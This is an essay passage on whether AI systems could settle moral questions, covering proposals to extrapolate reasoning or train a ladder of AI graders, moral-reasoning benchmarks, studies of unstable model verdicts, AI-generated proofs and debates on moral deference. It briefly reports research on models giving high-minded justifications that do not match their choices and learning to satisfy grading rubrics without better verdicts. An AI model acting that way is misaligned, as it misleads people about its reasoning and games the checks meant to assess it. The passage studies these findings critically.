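Suppose two systems follow the same rules about evidence, except that one gives more weight to the judgement that a sheriff must not frame an innocent man than to utilitarianism, and the other does the reverse. They will do equally well on problems in physics and forecasting, so their scores won't show which is right about the sheriff. Researchers could test a more general rule, such as always giving judgements about cases more weight than principles. But the result would depend on how reliable a system's judgements are in the subjects tested, and its judgements may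 be far more reliable about prime numbers than about justice.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that if excellent reasoning everywhere else is not enough, it is hard to see what could assure people that AI had the right answers. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter replied that people don't have to choose between assurance and simple extrapolation, because they can think about how ethics differs from the tested subjects and adjust for it. A response that appears to come from Bentham's Bulldog then suggested adding philosophical cases in which people are confident of the right answer. The commenter thought this avoided the question of how to decide which answers to label as right, and wanted people also to ask whether the systems' rules were plausible in themselves.

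Adding such cases would probably be useful, since they would screen out a system that defended slavery. But the test would then measure agreement with people on questions where they feel sure, so a system that is right where most people are wrong would lose marks.

Shulman claims less than Bentham's Bulldog's version requires. He thinks that extending tested rules to difficult topics would work better, and probably much better, than the way people reason about those topics now. When Wiblin asked for a moral controversy that AI might resolve, he avoided naming a current one because any example would offend somebody. One historical example he gave was the argument that women should be kept out of certain professions because they did not want to enter them. If that had been true, nobody would have needed to keep them out. Many moral disputes involve bad factual claims like this one, and the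 proposal is most convincing for these disputes because people can test reasoning about facts.

Another commenter predicted, half-jokingly, that superintelligent AI will tell people there are no objective moral truths, and that philosophers such as Bentham's Bulldog will refuse to believe it. They could reasonably refuse. Someone who dislikes a theorem can rerun the checker, but there is no such check for a moral verdict from Shulman's winners, so a philosopher could accept their whole record in physics and still deny that it carries over to ethics.

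### The ladder proposal

Bentham's Bulldog's other proposal relies on the claim that people are better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Most philosophers can tell that Derek Parfit's work is excellent without being able to match it.

Human philosophers would first design tests and grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers agreed with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train a system until it reasoned somewhat better than most of the graders. That system would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on. Developers could also run several such series at once and trust the conclusions on which the series converged.

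Grading competence instead of agreement is meant to avoid the problem of the panel whose members had already made up their minds about the sheriff. But Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally competent, in which case the ladder could go up forever without favouring either. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that philosophy is instead like biology, where anyone competent enough can see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists reached that point with the help of fossils and anatomy, and it is unclear what would help moral philosophers in the same way.

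The ladder also assumes that nothing important goes wrong between generations. As an illustration, if each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on the philosophers' standards intact, the chance that the standards survived would be about 60 per cent after ten generations (0.95¹⁰) and 36 per cent after twenty. A good system might repair an earlier mistake, but people could check only the earliest generations. Ladders that began with similar philosophers and similar training data might also all drift in the same direction, so their convergence would not show that the standards had survived.

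### How researchers grade moral reasoning

Nobody has carried out either proposal in full, but researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind them on existing models. Doing so requires a way to score moral reasoning without deciding which conclusion is right.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 moral dilemmas. Some are domestic, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI agent must decide what to do, for instance whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about these cases and gave each a weight between −3 and 3. A language model then judges which criteria an answer meets.

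To test whether the criteria favoured one side, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could be due to chance. So the benchmark roughly meets the ladder's requirement to grade competence without grading agreement. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show which conclusion is correct.

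Chiu and colleagues found almost no relation between models' scores for moral reasoning and their results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a family of models that had done very well in mathematics and programming contests, met only 27 per cent of the criteria for weighing considerations logically. A much smaller open model from the Qwen3 family met 65 per cent. In Dickens's trial, too, a model good at mathematics wrote poor formal philosophy.

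This evidence has limits. The scores are for the models' reasoning traces, the working they produce before answering, and the researchers had only summaries of these for several commercial models. Smaller models often score higher than larger ones from the same company, possibly because they write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. Companies also train their models in many ways at once, so comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of training on mathematics.

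Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the criteria themselves lowered the models' scores. They asked models to write criteria for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. The lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar then had AI models rewrite the criteria that broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. This changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

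Their result shows how much a score depends on wording, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well. AI models chose which criteria to loosen, and looser criteria are easier to meet. After the rewrite, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2, so the benchmark became much less able to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar also note that nobody knows how people would score on the same task, so the scores are little evidence about whether AI already reasons better than humans.

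### Whether training on checkable answers carries over

Controlled experiments are more informative because researchers can train copies of one model differently and compare them. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning also improved on other tasks, while models that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at them.

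Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how far the improvement goes. They trained one copy of a small model on 5,000 mathematics problems whose answers were checked automatically, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to open-ended requests, rose from 4 to 30 per cent. They trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a model that predicts human preferences, and it reached 61 per cent. This second copy also scored 79.2 per cent on a standard mathematics test, almost matching the first copy's 79.8. Skill carried over in both directions, but training on open-ended requests gave the better all-round model.

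None of those tests was about ethics. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the question. It tested differently trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on moral dilemmas.

| Further training | Score on MoReBench |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7 |
| Mathematics, with no limit on the length of reasoning | 53.0 |
| Mathematics, with a penalty for length | 48.7 |
| Instructions that a program can check, such as format rules | 52.3 |
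| Open-ended requests, graded with rubrics | 53.1 |
| Requests rewritten to suit the rubrics (QUBRIC) | 56.6 |

Of the two versions trained on mathematics, one scored higher than the original model and the other scored lower. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of two points may be due to chance, and the table gives no real evidence that training on mathematics helped or hurt.

The largest gain came from QUBRIC, a method of training with rubrics that uses no mathematics. Zhang, Feng and colleagues rewrote vague requests as concrete scenarios with a definite core answer. They compared the model's responses with those of stronger models and turned whatever the model had left out into criteria, which an AI judge marked as met or not met. The requests came from general conversations rather than ethics, so some ability carried over to moral dilemmas. But the benchmark also grades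 answers against a list of criteria, so the model may have become better either at moral reasoning or at writing answers that cover such a list.

Training on the moral dilemmas themselves has a much bigger effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used the MoReBench criteria as rewards, which raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.67 and another's from 0.44 to 0.69 (on a different scale from the table's). They trained and scored the models on the same benchmark, so the result mainly shows that models can learn to satisfy a rubric.

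In the same study, high-scoring answers to moral dilemmas resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems did. This should worry anyone who plans to trust AI systems wherever they agree. Moral questions may have fewer good answers than people think, but a shared rubric could also produce the resemblance by rewarding a particular kind of answer.

These experiments test competence by default more directly than they test Shulman's proposal. They train models in a skill in one subject and test for it in another, whereas he wants to find explicit rules that work and then apply them. The models are also small by today's standards, and a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may have picked up habits of reasoning that a 32-billion-parameter model lacks. But supporters of the transfer claim cannot yet point to an experiment in which training on mathematics clearly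 improved moral reasoning.

### Whether the judgements hold steady

People can check whether a system gives the same moral verdict when nothing relevant has changed, without agreeing on any moral premise. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) suggests putting the same proposal to a model in a positive and a negative form, which is an especially clean test. Logic fixes how the two answers must be related, so any mismatch is a mistake, whereas a mismatch between answers to two paraphrases might reflect a slight difference in meaning.

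In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgements form a ranking. They showed five models pairs of wrongs, each violating a different one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. A ranking requires transitivity, one of the assumptions in the mere addition paradox. The models met a lenient version of this requirement in 36 of 60 sets of comparisons, and a strict version in 8.

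Reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the ranking in 26 of 30 cases. Modest instability in the individual verdicts could produce a figure like this, because seven principles make 21 pairs and one changed verdict is enough to alter the ranking. If each verdict had an independent 10 per cent chance of changing, the whole ranking would stay the same with probability 0.9²¹, or 11 per cent. But some of the changes were drastic. In one set, reversing the order moved a principle from the top of Grok's ranking to second from the bottom.

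When Wasson and colleagues averaged all their results, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, with the same principles at the top and bottom as most people. For at least three of these models, the average matched none of the individual rankings behind it. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have concluded that the models had a settled moral outlook, which they did not show in any one set of results.

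The models in that study answered without reasoning first, which may have made them look less stable. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five models with their reasoning mode on and off. Rewording a scenario rarely changed the verdict, but the paper compared only ten pairs. Turning reasoning on changed between 1 and 9 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model. In every model, it changed the ethical theory given as the basis for the verdict more often than the verdict itself. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed most, reasoning seemed to increase agreement somewhat, but the sample was too small to be sure, and more agreement does not necessarily mean better judgement.

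*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts changed little when a story was altered superficially, but changed a lot when it was told from a different point of view. How researchers asked for the verdict could also determine whether a model blamed the narrator. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. They also cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who found that some human biases in moral decisions were stronger in models.

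Bentham's Bulldog expects superintelligent AI to be free of the standard human biases. These findings don't refute that, since they concern much weaker systems, but they suggest that the biases will not disappear just because a model gets good at mathematics. The findings also don't show that people do better. Human moral judgements also change with the order and framing of the options, and few of these studies gave people the same tests.

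### When a model grades its own arguments

To reward good reasoning, graders have to distinguish it from reasoning that merely reads well. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes "moral ventriloquism", in which models learn the language of mature moral thought from their training without the thinking behind it. Some mid-range models gave high-minded justifications that did not match their choices.

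*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles one rung of the ladder. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that the two duties in each, as formalized, could not both be met. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma, each from an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, judging their quality rather than whether it agreed with them, and the winning arguments received more reward.

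The grader was reasonably good. Where human raters strongly preferred one of two arguments, and the model gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with them 93 per cent of the time. Training had these effects on the model's moral judgements:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
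| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's answers became more decisive and depended less on the order of the options. It wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. But it still tended to take the narrator's side, accepted the user's framing slightly more often, and got slightly worse at fables, the one test with agreed answers. As a grader, however, it became less decisive, leaving 47 per cent of pairs unresolved, up from 34 per cent.

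A small model that grades itself is a poor substitute for a panel of philosophers, and a larger Gemma model gave contradictory grades much less often. But better graders might not remove the risk that rewarding good arguments leaves verdicts no better. The small model's grades mostly matched people's views about which arguments were good, and rewarding those arguments still did not improve the verdicts. Developers who try to carry good judgement over from checkable subjects would therefore have to test verdicts as well as arguments. On disputed moral questions, they could do this only with cases where they already felt sure of the answer.

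## The view that delegated answers miss the point of moral philosophy

Some philosophers would think it a mistake to get moral answers from an AI system, even one that had earned people's trust on moral questions. On their view, people do philosophy to understand something, and a correct answer from a trusted source may not improve their understanding. Mathematicians faced this objection first, because AI has already given them answers they cannot explain.

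### A theorem that nobody can explain

Mathematicians certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but so far they have learned little from it except that the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument in ordinary language, and that he said such a paper would run to 60,000 pages.

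De Toffoli and Duede think a proof like this lacks much of what mathematicians want from a proof. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians then used those ideas in their own work. A proof also gave readers reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians take many results on trust, but any of them could in principle check the proofs.

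The mathematician David Bessis made a related argument in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis 2026), which appeared in April 2026, before most of the year's results. It begins with Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. One of Bessis's own best theorems took only a few pages to prove, and he knew it was true as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that there ought to be some such theorem and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians adopted these definitions, which ended up in a 700-page book. But Bessis became much better known for solving an old conjecture with the help of one of them. If he is right about what is valuable in mathematics, AI has taken over the part of the work that mathematicians reward most, which need not be the most valuable.

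In an essay for Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman argues that people who let software check a mathematical claim miss the insight that comes from doubting it themselves. For example, someone might try to refute the claim that a straight line can meet a circle in at most two points by picturing a line that meets it three times. They will fail, and the failed attempt will convince them. Friedman thinks Lean mechanizes the doubter's role and gives its users a certificate without that insight, which is why he calls believing a certificate an appeal to authority.

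The loss may be temporary, because mathematicians can study an AI system's proof after accepting it. According to McBurnett, Terence Tao wants the profession to put more emphasis on that work.

### Whether a machine's proof can justify belief

Some philosophers think people who delegate answers to AI lose a kind of justification as well as understanding. Tanswell and Berg argued in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2025) that a proof generated by a language model cannot give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes.

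The argument for this view starts from the fact that people can have excellent reasons to believe a theorem without having a proof. For example, mathematicians can use the Miller–Rabin test to check whether a huge number is prime, with as small a chance of error as they like. That chance may be lower than the chance of a mistake in a published proof, yet mathematicians do not count a passed test as a proof. So reliability cannot be what makes something a proof. One suggestion is that the test lacks "transferability". An argument is transferable if a relevant expert would be convinced just by considering each of its steps.

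Tanswell and Berg's main argument adapts a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. A model learns from a finite number of examples, which fit many rules. It might have learned a version of addition in which 2 + 2 is 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it is 5. No amount of earlier success would rule this out. People also learn from limited examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way. Tanswell and Berg doubt that human readers would catch a model's mistakes, because the mistakes can occur even in routine passages and the fluent style hides them. They don't think autoformalization solves the problem either, since a model might translate a theorem into something trivial or add an assumption.

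Proof assistants address more of this objection than Tanswell and Berg acknowledge. A proof assistant's kernel would reject 2 + 2 = 5 on any line of a proof, and in the Riemann case people had also checked the formal statement and the axioms.

The point about transferability still holds, since no expert will be convinced by going through 17 million lines. But Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that no single person can take in the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, and mathematicians broadly accept that proof. Tanswell and Berg also note that many traditional proofs may not explain why their theorems are true. So a proof can justify belief without giving understanding. Anyone who objects to delegated answers has to show that understanding is worth having for its own sake, or that people need it for something else.

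### Kaufman's case against a pile of truths

Dan Kaufman, a retired philosophy professor, made the corresponding argument about philosophy in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (August 2026). He was responding to colleagues who think it doesn't matter how philosophers arrive at important truths, just as nobody would care how someone had found a cure for cancer.

Kaufman replies that philosophy has never produced a "pile of truths" and never will. Philosophers have disagreed for millennia about free will and about whether duties or consequences matter more, and theories come back after supposedly being refuted. He compares philosophy to literature. A philosophical work expresses its author's history, outlook and voice as well as examining a subject, so it matters where the ideas come from. He also considers conversation with other philosophers essential to the work, and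 thinks people give it up when they sit alone with a chatbot.

The post, on the blog Leiter Reports, drew a long discussion. The philosopher David Wallace replied that Kaufman had left out the questions that moved into the sciences as people made progress on them, such as whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. Wallace thinks Kaufman's case is stronger for the humanistic parts of philosophy. Even there, he would see a permanent gain in the rejection of the claim that slavery is good.

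Another participant replied that philosophers may not deserve the credit for this gain and that such a consensus can collapse quickly. That is possible, but most people would see its collapse as a loss of moral knowledge, which suggests they think there was something to know.

A.B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers accumulate results about arguments, even if not truths about the big questions. They may never learn which theory of the mind is correct, but they know which objections each theory faces and which versions fail. The impossibility theorems in population ethics are also results of this kind. Much of the work of finding such results is trying one objection or variation after another, which AI should be very good at. Another commenter argued that anyone who denies that philosophers discover even these small truths has to explain why philosophy is worth doing, except perhaps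 as a game like chess.

In his closing reply, Kaufman said he had denied only that philosophy makes the kind of progress many philosophers imagine, not that it makes progress at all. He can therefore accept that AI might help with small truths and still hold that something else matters more.

Wallace asked what that something is, using Daniel Dennett's book on free will, *Elbow Room*, as an example. The book might be valuable mainly for what it has done for readers, most of whom never met Dennett. If so, an equally good book by an AI system would be equally valuable, though Wallace doubts that AI will write one soon. Or the book might be valuable mainly for the process by which Dennett came to write it, which no AI system could replace. Mitchell-Yellin, a commenter, pointed out that the answer may differ for authors and readers, since authors may lose something by delegating that readers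 do not.

Most people who face a moral decision are like those who read moral philosophy rather than those who write it, since they want to know what to do. But they also have to act on the answer, and many philosophers think this gives them a reason to work it out themselves.

### The debate on moral deference

This debate predates chatbots. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Someone torn between a tasty steak and the suffering of animals asks the app and follows its advice. Howell is happy to rely on a map, but he thinks something is wrong with relying on the moral app, even if there are objective moral truths and the app reports them correctly.

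Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that someone who accepts a moral claim without the reasons for it may gain knowledge but not moral understanding, which consists of several abilities. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice and usually can't acquire them just by being told the answer.

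Hills also thinks that a right action is morally worthy only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives the correct change out of self-interest, so the action is right but has no moral worth. Hills says much the same of a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone said it was right. She still thinks that people who judge badly may do better to find a good adviser and follow the advice, just as someone who can't stop after one glass of wine shouldn't copy a person who can.

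Paulina Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) thinks there is nothing specially wrong with moral deference. She points out that people take moral advice all the time. In one of her examples, an engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money for the wedding. They have good reason to ask, because their own interests may bias them, or because the friend may be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Thinking further after they get the answer may only give them a chance to talk themselves out of it.

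Some cases of deference are disturbing. Sliwa imagines a man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit. She thinks the problem is that he needs to ask. Since he does, he should follow the advice.

Sliwa also answers Sarah McGrath, who thinks it is puzzling for people who believe in objective moral facts that moral deference seems odd. If there are such facts, and some are hard to discover, deferring to moral experts should seem no stranger than deferring to experts on geography. McGrath explains the oddity partly by arguing that nobody can test a supposed moral expert without relying on their own moral judgements. Sliwa replies that people can't test their own moral judgement independently either, so the lack of an independent test gives them no reason to prefer their own judgement to a friend's. She adds that the same is true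 in mathematics, where people can assess someone's reliability only by using their own mathematical reasoning or that of others they trust.

Her first reply still works, but proof assistants have weakened the comparison with mathematics, because people can now check someone's proofs without judging the reasoning themselves.

### A person who gives up meat because an AI says so

The standard example in this debate comes from Hills. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. She asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Suppose instead that Eleanor asks an AI system whose moral judgement is more reliable than hers. She stops eating meat, but the only reason she can give is that the AI said it was wrong.

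Howell sees no problem in deferring to an adviser about facts, such as whether an animal can suffer or how one person's abstaining affects the market. He is somewhat troubled if the adviser works out what a person's own values imply, and most troubled if the person adopts a new value from the adviser.

In the last case, Eleanor doesn't know whether the verdict extends to mussels, eggs from a neighbour's hens, or meat grown from cells in a factory. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, all three may be acceptable, but if it is wrong because of its effect on the climate, the answer for factory-grown meat depends on how much energy the factory uses. She can ask the AI about each new case, but first she has to notice that it raises a question, which takes some of the understanding she lacks. So even someone who cares only about deciding well has a reason to want to understand.

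Eleanor's feelings may not follow her new belief either. According to Hills, Howell thinks that a person who defers may lack the motives and intuitions that normally go with a moral belief, and that the belief may not connect with the rest of what they think. Eleanor might know that eating meat is wrong but not feel that it is, and give in when she is offered a steak. Hills replies that people who reach a moral belief by intuition can have the same trouble, and that trusting a reliable adviser may be a first step towards better judgement. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list of abilities can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. If so, Eleanor might learn more from a day at a slaughterhouse than from any explanation.

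By Hills's standard, Eleanor's decision to give up meat also lacks moral worth, because she makes it for the wrong reason. Sliwa would reply that asking a better judge because one wants to do the right thing is itself morally worthy. It would be worse to ignore an adviser one believed to be reliable in order to earn more credit for the decision.

Sliwa's argument is the stronger one when a mistake would harm other people or animals. Suppose Eleanor would get 70 out of 100 such questions right by herself, and the AI system would get 90 right. If she judges for herself, she makes 20 more wrong decisions, and it is hard to see how her understanding could be worth that to those she harms. If she would get 89 right, she could reasonably prefer to think for herself.

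But these figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. Sliwa doesn't think Eleanor should rely on her friend, because the question is so controversial that another, equally sensible friend might have given the opposite answer. She says the same about a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. Her defence of deference therefore covers disputed questions only if people can tell which adviser is right. These are probably the questions on which people would most want an AI system's help, and different systems may give different answers to them.

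Eleanor could avoid much of the loss by asking the AI for its reasons. Hills objects to accepting a bare verdict, which *Testimony and Moral Understanding (2013)* argues may be less than ideal without being bad. The main arguments about eating meat take only a few minutes to state, and an AI system could answer questions about them for as long as Eleanor liked. If those arguments convinced her, she would no longer be deferring in Howell's sense, because her own reasons would sustain the belief. But she would be relying on her own ability to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

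### Accepting a theorem on the same terms

A number theorist who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because several checkers accepted its proof also can't say why it is true, but this hardly limits what they can do with it. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the hypothesis, and they can now drop the assumption without reading any of Alpöge's code, because the formal statement specifies exactly what the theorem covers. Eleanor needs the reasons behind "Eating meat is wrong" to apply it to new cases, because the sentence doesn't specify exactly what it covers.

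Most people also wouldn't see anything wrong with the number theorist's character. Mathematicians can rely on theorems they proved years ago even if they have forgotten the proofs. Howell contrasts ordinary amnesia with a moral kind. Someone who has forgotten their wife's name should believe their old records of it. But if they have lost their moral views and discover that they used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd to adopt that belief again just because they once held it. Doubts about an adviser's honesty can't explain the difference, since nobody else is involved.

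The mathematicians are worse off than Eleanor in another way. She can ask why eating meat is wrong and get an answer she can understand, whereas a number theorist who asks why the Riemann hypothesis is true would get a 60,000-page proof. If AI systems ever produced moral arguments of that length, people would have to choose between acting on a verdict they could not explain and ignoring one that might be right.

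## Whether moral premises can be tested against anything

The four positions disagree about whether anything could show that a moral premise is true. If nothing could, an AI system's moral conclusions are only as good as the assumptions it was given or picked up in training. Mathematicians don't prove their axioms either, and a kernel checks proofs without testing the axioms. Yet people who think moral premises can't be tested usually contrast ethics with mathematics.

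### How mathematicians defend their axioms

According to the axiom of choice, for any collection of non-empty, non-overlapping sets, there is a set with exactly one member from each. One of Lean's three standard axioms is a version of it. When Ernst Zermelo relied on it in 1904, several leading mathematicians objected to assuming that such a set exists without a rule for picking its members. Twenty years later Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each as big as the original. Most mathematicians accepted this counterintuitive result and kept the axiom, because so much of algebra and analysis depends on it. A utilitarian makes a similar choice in keeping utilitarianism and accepting that a sheriff should frame an innocent person if that would prevent a deadly riot.

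Kurt Gödel described this kind of defence in 1947. He thought an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that people would have to accept it as they accept a well-established theory in physics, even if it wasn't obvious in itself. The philosopher Penelope Maddy calls such reasons extrinsic, and calls reasons that come from the idea of a set intrinsic. She has documented how set theorists use both.

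Moral philosophers also judge principles by their consequences, for example when they reject average utilitarianism because of what it implies about torture. But some consequences of a mathematical axiom can be verified. Suppose a new axiom about infinite sets implied that a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers below a million. A computer could try all of those numbers, and a single solution would refute the axiom. Philosophers can compare a moral principle's consequences only with people's judgements about cases.

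Calculation can't settle every question in set theory, though. The continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms, if consistent, neither prove nor refute it. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers. Of those who answered a question about the hypothesis, 38 per cent thought that whether it is true has a definite answer, even if nobody knows it, and 29 per cent thought that it doesn't.

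### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

Clarke-Doane (2024) argues in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, a summary of his book comparing the two subjects, that mathematical beliefs have no better claim than moral beliefs to be self-evident, provable or supported by observation. Anyone who denies that there are moral facts because nobody could know them should therefore deny mathematical facts too. In another book, he argues that disagreements over axioms are ultimately disagreements over intuitions, as disagreements about the sheriff seem to be.

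The philosopher Gilbert Harman had pointed out that physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, but never seem to need moral principles to do so. This is a good reason to trust the mathematics that physicists use, but a much weaker reason to trust the axiom of choice or claims about very large infinite sets. Clarke-Doane's comparison between mathematics and morality is therefore most convincing for those parts of mathematics and least convincing for ordinary arithmetic.

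Clarke-Doane thinks mathematics and morality differ in another way. Euclid assumed that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. Mathematicians later found consistent geometries without this assumption. They now study all of these geometries and no longer ask which is true, except as a question about physical space. Clarke-Doane would treat the axiom of choice similarly, because he thinks mathematical reality contains both structures that satisfy it and structures that don't. In his replies to critics, he makes an exception for arithmetic, where he thinks there is only one set of facts.

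This solution doesn't help someone who has to act. A sheriff might learn that framing the man is right according to one notion of "ought" and wrong according to another, but he still has to decide whether to frame him. Practical questions need a single answer, and Clarke-Doane concludes that they are more objective than mathematical ones in this sense. But he also concludes that no facts settle them, since a person who knew every fact about every kind of "ought" would still have to decide what to do. Eklund, another philosopher, thinks the idea of many competing "oughts" has serious problems, which Clarke-Doane largely passes over.

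Even if Clarke-Doane is wrong about the facts, his point about action makes moral premises harder to test than axioms. An AI system could do useful mathematics by working out what follows with and without the axiom of choice, but the sheriff has to act and so needs a test that favours one moral premise over the other.

### Scoring coherence

One possible test of a moral premise is how well it fits with everything else a person believes. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium already rely on this test, and Beisbart and colleagues made it precise enough for a computer to carry out.

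Their model starts with a list of sentences on some topic and a record of which sentences imply which. A person accepts some of the sentences, called commitments, and adopts a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. The model gives this combination a score,

Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F,

where the three weights α add up to 1. The other letters stand for three virtues:

- A, or account, is high if the theory implies the person's commitments and nothing else.
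- S, or systematicity, is high if a few principles imply many sentences.
- F, or faithfulness, is high if the person has kept most of their initial commitments.

The score for each virtue is 1 − x², where x measures how far the person falls short. For account, each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1, each implication the person has not accepted adds 0.3, and x is the total divided by the number of sentences. For faithfulness, x is the share of the person's initial acceptances and rejections that they have since reversed or dropped. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory, including the principles themselves.

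The person first picks the theory that scores best with their current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops. In their examples, they weight account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has four sentences:

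1. A judge must not have an innocent person framed and executed to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five.
4. One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. Someone who starts by accepting the first three could adopt sentence 4 as their only principle and give up sentence 2. Or they could keep all three judgements, treat each as a principle, and reject sentence 4. Freivogel's weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 give the following scores.

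| | Adopt sentence 4 | Keep sentences 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 − (0/4)² = 1 | 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375 | 1 − (0/4)² = 1 |
| Total score | 0.994 | 0.913 |

So according to the model, this person should stop believing that the bystander may divert the trolley. Most philosophers would keep that belief. In the PhilPapers Survey, 63 per cent said that one ought to divert the trolley and 13 per cent said that one ought not to.

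The result depends on the weights. Keeping all three judgements scores higher than adopting sentence 4 if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. With weights of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, for instance, keeping the judgements scores 0.988 and adopting sentence 4 scores 0.975. The result also depends on which sentences are on the list. If someone added a fifth sentence that implied all three judgements, a person could adopt it as their only principle without giving up any of the judgements, and would get the maximum score of 1. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a convincing principle of that kind.

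### Whether different starting points lead to the same end

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long suspected that people who start with different moral views will end with views that still differ from each other but are each perfectly coherent. Freivogel tested this with 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical relations among seven sentences. He gave each set two random starting points and looked for full equilibria, in which the theory implies exactly what the person accepts and no other combination of the two scores higher.

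About half of the starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27 per cent) both led to the same one. Freivogel also used a more lenient standard, under which two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Of the pairs he examined, 7 per cent were compatible at the start and 31 per cent at the end.

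He then tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each of 30 further sets. They typically led to only 22 different full equilibria, so reflection ruled out a great deal. But in every set, each sentence was accepted in some equilibria and rejected in others, so someone who trusted only what all the full equilibria had in common could not have accepted or rejected any sentence.

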